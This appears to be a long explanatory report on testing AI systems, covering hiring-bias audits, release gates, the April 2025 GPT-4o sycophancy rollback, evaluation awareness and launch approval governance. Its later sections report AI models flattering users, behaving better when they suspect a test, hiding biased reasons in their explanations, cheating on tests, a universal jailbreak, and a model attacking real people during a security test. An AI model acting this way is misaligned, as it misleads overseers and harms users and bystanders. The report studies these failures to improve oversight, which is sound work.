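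p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

This rearranges to (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y). Balance requires x and y to be the same for both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when x is 0 and y is 1, so every qualified person scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The paper also proved an approximate version: if a tool nearly meets the three conditions, either p is nearly equal for the two groups or the tool's predictions are nearly perfect.

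Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, dealt with yes-or-no decisions like those in the table. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom the tool selects, the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified people whom it rejects, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of those selected who are qualified. For any group with both qualified and unqualified members, from which the tool selects at least some of the qualified:

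FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If p differs between two groups and the tool's selections are equally but imperfectly reliable in both, the two error rates cannot both be equal across the groups. The tool in the table has equal error rates, so the reliability of its selections must differ. To raise PPV in group B to 80% while still selecting 16 of the 20 qualified people, the team would have to cut the share of unqualified people selected from 20% to 5%, or from 16 people to four. The tool would then select 20 people from group B and 50 from group A, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.64 to 0.40.

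The conflict the theorems describe may be too small to matter if the groups have nearly the same share of qualified people. The theorems also assume that somebody knows who is qualified. In practice, the "qualified" label often comes from past managers' ratings. If those managers underrated people in group B, the group's true share of qualified applicants could be well above 20%. A test that uses the same ratings as its answer key would show equal error rates and miss the unfairness.

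US law also limits what a team can do about a failed test. The most direct way to equalise any one measure is to set a different cut-off for each group, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from varying cut-offs or adjusting scores by race or sex on employment tests. The Office of Legal Counsel treats even a neutral-looking change as intentional discrimination if the employer made it to alter the racial balance. Courts may not accept that view, but a company's lawyers will have to consider it. The safest fix is probably one that also makes the tool better at identifying good workers, such as removing a criterion unrelated to the job.

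### A lottery would pass

If the CV tool ignored the CVs and selected 30% of applicants at random, it would select about 30% of each group, so its impact ratio would be 1.00 on average. Its error rates would also be about equal across groups, because it would select about 30% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified applicants in each. Among common fairness measures, only the reliability of its selections (the share of selected applicants who are qualified) would differ between groups, and only if the groups had different shares of qualified applicants.

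Passing the four-fifths rule is therefore no evidence that a tool works, and a nearly useless tool could have an excellent fairness report. This matters because buyers of hiring software may see a bias result before they see any evidence on accuracy.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, makes the related point in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act is whether it measures what the job requires. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact must justify the procedure with a validation study. The employer can show that the test's content resembles the job, that the test measures a trait the job demands, or that scores predict performance at work, which the lottery's results would not.

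The Office of Legal Counsel considers these studies far too burdensome. It counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for the first kind alone, and would presume that selection procedures are job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. The complaint about paperwork has some merit, especially for a small employer. The presumption is harder to accept for a machine-learning model, because the model may rely on patterns that its makers have not identified, so nobody can say in advance whether those patterns are arbitrary.

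Another gap is that the guidelines require validation only where there is adverse impact, so a tool that performs equally badly for all groups doesn't have to be validated. A company can close this gap in its own policy by testing both accuracy and bias. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) did this when it compared general language models with a model built for hiring.

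### Who is missing from the data

The team can calculate selection rates by sex or race only for applicants who disclose that information, and many leave those questions blank. Suppose that, among applicants who answered, the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.84, and the team records a pass. If another 50 women left the question blank and the tool selected ten of them, the true selection rate for women is 52 out of 150, and the ratio is 0.69, which would fail.

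Some teams guess missing group data from names or postcodes. Wrong guesses tend to hide bias because they mix the groups together. Suppose two groups of equal size have selection rates of 50% and 38%, a ratio of 0.76. If the guesses put a random 20% of each group into the other, the measured rates will be 47.6% and 40.4%. The ratio rises to 0.85, so a tool that should fail the test passes it.

US employers may soon have less of this data, because the EEOC intends to drop the requirement to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. On 8 December 2026 the agency also voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that companies misused the figures to make decisions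 by race and sex. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, said that discrimination would be harder to prove without them. The loss of these reports matters less for bias tests, because they cover a company's workforce and never contained the selection rates a test needs.

Disability bias is also becoming harder to test for. In August 2026 the US government stopped collecting disability information from federal contractors' applicants and employees, according to Littler's *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability* (2026). Employers may still need data on race and sex under some state laws, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes.

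Even with complete data, a team can miss a disparity if it checks one characteristic at a time. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool selects 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women. It has selected half of each sex and half of each race, so the impact ratios for sex and for race are both 1.00. But the ratio for Black men compared with white men is 0.67. Checking combined groups would reveal this, and New York City's bias audit law requires it for sex and race. However, each combined group has fewer people, so the problem of small samples returns.

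The result can also change because different people apply. Say the tool selects 50% of men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.80. The company then advertises more widely and attracts another 100 women, of whom the tool selects 20. Twenty more women get interviews, but the selection rate for women falls to 30% and the ratio to 0.60. A company could also raise its ratio by discouraging all but the strongest women from applying. The 1978 guidelines take both situations into account, but an automated dashboard that compares the ratio with 0.80 each month probably doesn't.

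### Language models that read CVs

Teams often avoid the problem of missing data by writing their own test cases. They make two versions of a CV that differ only in a name or pronoun and see whether the system's decision changes. If it does, the name or pronoun must be the cause, unless the system's answers vary randomly. Matched CVs give much stronger evidence about causes than an impact ratio does, but they leave out differences between real applicants. A tool that rejects anyone with a career gap would treat every matched pair identically and could still reject far more women.

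Earlier researchers had used matched tests on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked whether this held in a test closer to real hiring. They used 111 real CVs from the information technology category of an existing dataset and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. In the simple version of the test, the four open models showed gaps of less than about two percentage points in interview rates between Black and white candidates.

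Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, as an employer might. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. When the commercial models had to reason step by step before answering, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

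Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. It persisted at a similar size after the researchers removed the diversity language from Meta's careers page, which might have explained it. The direction may not hold for other kinds of system. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that rank CVs by how closely they match a job description, and found that these favoured white-associated names in 85% of cases. A team that tests only for the bias it expects could easily miss a different one.

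Removing names from the CVs did not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The open models they tested favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college can also signal other things, such as prestige, so this evidence is a little weaker than the evidence from names.

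The models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning mentioned neither. This weakens any policy in which a human reviewer checks the model's stated reasons, because each explanation can look sensible by itself.

The researchers had more success changing the models internally. They recorded a model's average internal activity while it read text about people from different groups, and used the difference to find a direction associated with race or gender. Then, as the model processed a CV, they shifted its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, usually below 1. Most models lost little general ability, although one dropped 3.7 points on a standard knowledge test. The method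 requires access to a model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model from another firm cannot apply it without that firm's help.

These models are now old, and the gaps may be quite different in current ones. The experiment also simplified real recruitment by mostly leaving out detailed job descriptions, and it covered only Black and white candidates and men and women. Even so, it exposes a weakness in a common arrangement. A vendor tests its tool once with a standard prompt, then each client adds its own company description and hiring instructions and ends up using a combination that nobody has tested. A policy could require a new test whenever the prompt changes, since matched CVs are easy to run. It would also need to fix the number of CVs and the limit in advance, or a team could keep rewording the prompt until it passed.

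### Repairs that began with a test

Despite these problems, bias tests find disparities that people would otherwise miss. A rejected applicant sees one decision and cannot tell whether the tool favours other groups. Even a recruiter who reads hundreds of CVs would struggle to notice an 11-point gap.

The best-documented repair concerns face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified people in photographs as male or female. The programs made few mistakes overall, but breaking the results down by both sex and skin tone showed error rates as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

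Within seven months, all three companies had released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the original study, and found that these misclassified about 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women, respectively. This suggests that being tested made a difference, but the comparison is not clean because there are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos.

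The researchers were outsiders who named the companies in public, which created much more pressure than an internal test does. Staff who run an internal test can also choose fairness measures that make the product look good. The repairs applied to only one task and one set of photographs.

According to a 2018 Reuters report, Amazon's engineers found that their experimental CV-ranking tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The tool had been trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men. The engineers made it neutral to the terms they had found, but could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways. Amazon eventually disbanded the team.

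## Release tests and what a pass shows

Anyone who tests a finished AI system can miss defects they did not think to look for, as Amazon's engineers did. A team may run thousands of test cases, have experts and real customers try the system, and still launch it with a serious defect because none of those tests was likely to reveal it.

### Four kinds of test

Suppose a retailer has built a chatbot that answers customers' questions about orders and refunds. The team would probably start with a fixed test set, a list of inputs prepared in advance with the right answers or marking rules. It might contain 2,000 questions, such as whether a customer can return opened headphones after 20 days. Software marks the answers, so the team can repeat the test on every new version and see at once whether any results have got worse. But the set contains only questions that somebody thought to write. It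 also becomes less useful over time, because a team that fixes each failure and tests again will gradually fit the chatbot to those 2,000 questions. The team can reduce this problem by hiding some of the questions from the developers until the final test.

Expert probing is less structured. Specialists talk to the system and follow up on anything odd. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls the company's version "vibe checks". When OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT, experienced staff spent time with the new model and judged whether it behaved as intended. Experts can notice problems that nobody has written a test for, but it is hard to set a pass mark for their impressions.

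Outside experts are more independent than the company's own staff, though they usually work on the developer's terms. The nonprofit evaluator METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026 to judge how much AI research the model could do alone. METR (2026) accessed the model through a programming interface and received some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the draft summary before METR signed off the final text. The observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early".

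A test result applies only to the version and settings tested. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A test without those safeguards shows what the model can do, and a test with them shows what an ordinary customer can get from it. A policy should state which test it requires.

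In red teaming, testers act as hostile users and try to provoke harmful behaviour, such as getting the retailer's chatbot to grant an undeserved refund or reveal another customer's address. With the most capable models, they may look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models, took minutes to find one in one generation of models and several hours in a later generation. Despite this large improvement, every system it tested was still vulnerable to some bypass. If red-teamers find nothing, the team has learned that people with those skills could not break the system in the time they had, but attackers may have months.

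Finally, the team can release the system to a few users and compare their experience with that of people on the old version, which is called an A/B test. OpenAI's comparisons used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage patterns. Real customers ask things that no tester would think of. However, these measures are averages, which can rise even if a few people get much worse answers. The trial may also be too small. If a defect affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 10,000 users has a 37% chance of including nobody affected. If the trial does include an affected user, the company has found the defect by harming a customer, so a trial can't replace the earlier tests.

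### Blocking tests and tracked results

For each test, the team must also decide whether a bad result will stop the launch. In April 2025, the OpenAI tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harms by malicious users. The company also tested for other misbehaviour, such as deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), but it used those results more to track overall progress than to hold back a particular model.

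Companies have good reasons to track some test results without blocking releases over them. A new test may be noisy, and nobody may know yet which scores correspond to real harm. If a company blocks releases based on the test too early, it will hold back sound systems, and staff will learn to work around the test. Tracking the results over a few releases would help the company choose a sensible limit.

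A company can track a test result for years without setting a limit that would stop a launch. It can truthfully say that it "tests for deception" with or without such a limit. An outsider can check for one by asking which result would have stopped the last launch, and whether anyone wrote that down beforehand.

The result of a release test may be unclear even for very serious dangers. Anthropic assessed the biological risk of Mythos 5.2 partly by having teams of specialists use it on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its higher threshold for biology. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that decision but asks what kind of higher number would have changed it.

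Anthropic did have other evidence. No team's report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still often made errors of judgement. A single cut-off in days would be a crude way to weigh all that. But without any advance commitment, people can nearly always find reasons to accept the latest number, especially if it is only slightly higher than the last.

A policy that only requires each version to be about as good as the last can let quality decline over many releases. Suppose a retailer's chatbot gives correct refund advice 97% of the time, and the policy allows a drop of one percentage point per release because smaller differences may be noise. After ten releases, the chatbot could be down to 87% without failing a single test. A fixed minimum accuracy would prevent this.

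### The chance of a defect after a pass

Suppose 1,000 candidate systems reach a gate and 200 of them have a serious defect. The gate catches 60% of the defective systems and wrongly stops 5% of the sound ones. Then 80 defective and 760 sound systems pass, so about 9.5% of the 840 systems that pass are defective.

In general, let d be the share of candidates that are defective, m the miss rate, and f the share of sound systems that the gate wrongly stops:

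chance of a defect after a pass = (d × m) / (d × m + (1 − d) × (1 − f))

Passing this release test therefore cuts the chance of a serious defect by about half. That may be enough for software that recommends socks to shoe buyers, but probably not for a tool that will score a million job applicants.

The result depends heavily on d, the share of candidates that are defective, which is unrelated to the quality of the test. If half of the candidates were defective, about 30% of those that passed would be too. If only 2% were defective, less than 1% of those that passed would be. So a pass gives less assurance about a new kind of system built in a hurry than about a minor update to a stable one, even if both get the same score.

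Adding gates can help a lot. If three gates have the same error rates and their mistakes are independent, only about 13 of the 200 defective systems will get through all of them.

| | At the start | After one gate | After three independent gates | After three gates with the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective systems | 200 | 80 | 13 | 80 |
| Sound systems | 800 | 760 | 686 | 760 |
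| Chance of a defect | 20% | 9.5% | 1.8% | 9.5% |

The cost is that the company now wrongly stops 114 sound systems instead of 40.

Independence means that a defective system that has passed one gate is no more likely than any other defective system to pass the next. This condition is hard to meet, because the same people may have written all three tests from the same list of worries, or used the same data. In the last column of the table, the gates make identical mistakes, so the second and third add nothing. If they miss the same defects but wrongly stop different sound systems, the chance of a defect rises to 10.4%, because the extra gates remove only sound systems.

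Real gates probably overlap in part. Suppose that 40 of the 200 defective systems have a kind of defect that no gate looks for, and that each gate independently catches 75% of the other 160. Each gate still catches 60% of the defective systems overall. After three gates, about 42 defective systems remain, and a system that has passed all three has a 5.8% chance of being defective. A fourth gate of the same kind would leave that chance almost unchanged, at 5.9%, since nearly all the remaining defects are ones these gates can't find. The company would do better to spend the money on a different kind of test, or on testers with a different background.

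These figures also apply only if each system gets one attempt. Suppose a team can resubmit a failed system unchanged, and the result depends partly on luck because the system's answers vary from run to run. With three independent attempts, a defective system has a 78% chance of passing at least once, and the chance that a passing system is defective rises from 9.5% to about 16%. If the company recorded failed attempts, the approver would at least know about them.

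A company is unlikely to know how often its release tests miss defects, but it can estimate this by testing some systems with known defects and counting how many pass. AISI did something similar with the software it uses to detect models cheating in its tests. It ran the software on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many the software missed, and it treats the software's counts of cheating as lower bounds. Estimates of this kind are likely to be too low, because the examples include only kinds of defect that somebody already knows about.

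### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose the retailer's testers hold 300 realistic conversations with the chatbot and find no serious errors. By the "rule of three", after n trials with no failures, the team can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 trials, that limit is 1%, so a chatbot that passes this test could still make close to 10,000 serious errors in a million conversations.

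The rule takes only a few steps to derive. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A chatbot that fails in 1% of conversations has about a 5% chance of completing 300 of them without a failure.

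The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. But 300 trials are too few to distinguish a very good chatbot from a mediocre one. A chatbot that fails once in every 1,000 conversations has a 74% chance of passing all 300, and would still fail about 1,000 times in a million conversations. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and to rule out one in a million, about three million. If the team finds and fixes a failure, the count should start again, because the fix has produced a different system.

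Large language models can make it practical to run this many trials by simulating customers and grading the answers. But a grader that misses failures weakens the result. If it misses 40% of them, 300 trials with no recorded failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.7%.

The trials also need to resemble real use. Three hundred polite questions from employees give little evidence of how the system will handle customers who are furious or who paste in a long chain of emails. Three hundred versions of one question may give little more evidence than a single trial. The rule also does not cover deliberate attacks, because attackers do not choose their words at random. Someone who knows a trick that works can use it whenever they like, even if it would appear by chance in only one prompt in a billion.

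For the largest products, even very low failure rates affect many people. In the spring of 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had only one conversation a week, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean 50,000 failures every week.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. The company was seeing more requests for deeply personal advice in ChatGPT than it had a year earlier.

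OpenAI traced the problem to training. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so their ratings probably increased the sycophancy.

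The combined model then went through review. Results on the fixed test sets, which covered maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include that work.

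Only the expert testers gave any warning. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these vague impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The gates seem to have had the same blind spot. Training had rewarded the model partly for thumbs-up ratings, and the A/B test then counted those ratings as one sign of success. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, so the A/B test was poor evidence about this defect, although it might have been good evidence about others.

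Testers probably have vague misgivings about many sound models, so the decision is easier to criticise in hindsight than it was at the time. Suppose they feel uneasy about 60% of seriously defective systems and 30% of sound ones. If a system has a 9.5% chance of a defect after its other tests, their unease raises that to about 17%. That would justify delaying the update for a few days to find out what the testers had noticed, but hardly abandoning it. A simple check would have been to show the model the same mediocre essay many times, sometimes as the user's own work and sometimes as a stranger's, and compare the praise.

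OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend after release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days.

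On 2 May OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give expert spot checks more weight, release some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, improve its test sets and A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

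OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance. It concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. But its own checklist reserved red teaming for frontier models and for new product features that carried particular risks, and a team could easily class a change in personality as neither.

OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy is the easiest to check. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included sycophancy results, so the company was measuring the problem by then. The results do not show whether a bad score would have stopped the launch. The promise to block launches based on qualitative evidence is much harder to verify, because outsiders rarely hear about a launch that did not happen. OpenAI could provide good evidence by publishing a list of the updates it had delayed and the reasons.

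A new test can also lead developers to overcorrect. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A company that measured only sycophancy would have missed that increase.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the system behaves in the test as it will in use. This is a safe assumption for a simple CV scorer, which always gives the same CV the same score. A large language model, however, may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness". Signs that a situation is artificial include a company that doesn't seem to exist or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. If the model then behaves better than it otherwise would, the test result is too favourable.

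Suppose defective models recognise half of the tests at the gate described earlier and behave well whenever they do. The gate would then catch 30% of defective systems instead of 60%, and the chance of a defect after a pass would rise from 9.5% to about 16%. Extra gates may not help much, because a model that recognises one artificial scenario will probably recognise others. The gates could therefore share a blind spot even if different people wrote their tests.

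Britain's AISI found in pre-release testing that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some are weakening faster than the researchers expected, according to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). In 96% of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

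The 96% may include runs in which the model considered whether it was in a test and decided it was not. Still, such a high figure makes it very hard to exclude the doubtful runs. If a team ran 300 trials and kept only those with no sign of suspicion, it would have about 12 left. Even with no failures in those 12, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 22%.

Anthropic measures whether awareness of a test influenced what the model did. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity, because models do not always mention that they suspect a test, as Anthropic had already said of the earlier Mythos 5. For Mythos 5.2, they found such an influence on a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), quotes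 these figures from the model's system card.

cheema credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure the awareness, but objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a fair complaint. If awareness mostly led the model to word its answers more carefully, the audit results would need only a small correction. If it often stopped the model from doing something harmful, they might need a very large one. Anthropic's published guidance for Claude tells it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test, and a model that did so could be as suspicious as it liked without spoiling the evidence.

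A higher score could reflect better training or a model's greater awareness of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about which of these explains why newer models behaved better. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

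A failed test is more reliable evidence than a pass. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company discussed the change in its August risk report and attributes it to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents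 in cybersecurity tests.

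## Approval to launch and who can refuse it

After a team finishes testing, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough. On most checklists this decision is the sign-off, and it is the company's last chance to stop a defective system before outsiders depend on it. The sign-off protects those outsiders only if the person giving it has seen the results and is free to refuse.

### From test results to a signature

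Suppose the hiring tool still selects men and women at rates seven percentage points apart, two more than the team's own limit. The data scientist who measured the gap writes a 30-page test report. A product manager condenses it into one slide for the launch meeting, with the line "fairness testing complete, remaining gap documented". The vice president sees the slide and signs. She has approved the launch after a review of the test results, although nobody told her that the tool failed its release criterion.

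A company can prevent this fairly easily by having testers send their results straight to the approver, with each criterion next to the measured figure. The sign-off should also name the exact version the team tested.

Many approvals come with conditions, such as "approved, provided that the team closes the gap within 90 days". Such a condition works as a gate if the approval lapses and the tool goes offline on day 91 unless the team has shown a better result. If the team only has to give the committee an update, the condition is a plan, like the ones that Microsoft's 2022 Standard accepted after some failed tests.

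A policy also needs exceptions, so that an urgent security fix doesn't have to wait two weeks for a committee meeting. Each exception should have a written reason, an expiry date and an approver outside the product's chain of command. The policy must also say what happens when reviewers don't answer. If silence counts as consent after ten days, any project that an overworked committee has no time to read will be approved without review.

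Spoken exceptions are particularly easy to get wrong. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no. This is one person's account of a private conversation, but a rule requiring written clearance from the lawyers would have made Altman's claim easy to check.

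### Managers, committees and boards

The product's managers know it best and can decide within a day, but they also have the most to gain from a launch. Suppose a two-week delay would cost the company $300,000 in sales and let the team find and fix any serious defect. Launching with such a defect would cost the company $2 million in refunds and legal fees, and wrongly rejected applicants $10 million in wages. With a 9.5% chance of a defect, as after the single gate in the previous section, the expected cost of launching now is $190,000 for the company and $1.14 million for the company and applicants combined.

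A manager who counts only the company's losses will launch, because on that basis a delay is justified only if the chance of a defect is above 15%. A manager who also counts the applicants' losses will wait, because the threshold is then 2.5%. The two can disagree about the launch even if they agree completely about the test results.

Moving the decision to a committee helps only if its members consider different losses or gain less from an early launch. A committee of product heads who each have their own launch next month may not be much stricter than the original manager. A separate committee does see many projects, however, so it can notice when a problem one team considers unusual is the fourth of its kind this year.

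Some committees can only advise. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and the board may reverse that decision. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. There is a reasonable case for letting an executive decide, because one person is easier to blame than a committee, but the executive can then overrule the safety specialists. A policy can make overruling them harder by requiring the executive to send the board written reasons.

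People also have to feel able to object. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman in October 2026. According to their letter, which cited the New York Times, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The letter also questioned the firing of three safety researchers. OpenAI has said it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns, and the researchers deny having shared confidential information outside the company. Whichever side is right, a reviewer considering whether to refuse a launch may well remember the dismissals.

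A board of directors can overrule the chief executive, but it meets infrequently and gets most of its information from the executives it oversees. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication to it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026). Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. But another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was exercising meaningful oversight of the company, Piedmont Exedra reported.

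OpenAI's nonprofit foundation still controls the company. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The page is hostile to OpenAI, but the objection is fair because two boards with nearly the same members are unlikely to give independent opinions.

Microsoft's central reviewers handled nearly 2,500 products and features in a year, more than any board could examine. It makes more sense for managers to approve small updates, for a committee to have the power to block sensitive launches, and for the board to handle only disputes and the few systems that could do the most damage.

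### The Bing test in India

A committee with a veto can only refuse launches it knows about. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and defined capability levels that trigger a review before a model's first release. They used the board for several models, including GPT-4.

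In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Two years later Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the New York Times, in a story republished by the NZ Herald, that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which was unreleased at the time of the test. He said he had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. By his account, the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

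Microsoft's explanations changed. In February 2023 the company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Its spokesman Frank Shaw then disputed Kokotajlo's claims, saying the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

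The same article summarises an April 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker, who drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. They reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board. McCauley learned of the test informally, after an OpenAI board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Kokotajlo's account of the missing approval was second-hand, but the New Yorker's findings support it, and Microsoft's confirmation removes the company's main ground for denying it.

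A policy that requires approval before "release" may have a weakness, because a team can decide that a quiet trial in one country is only a test and doesn't need approval. But the people in India who used Bing in such a trial were members of the public. A better policy would require approval before anyone outside the company uses the system.

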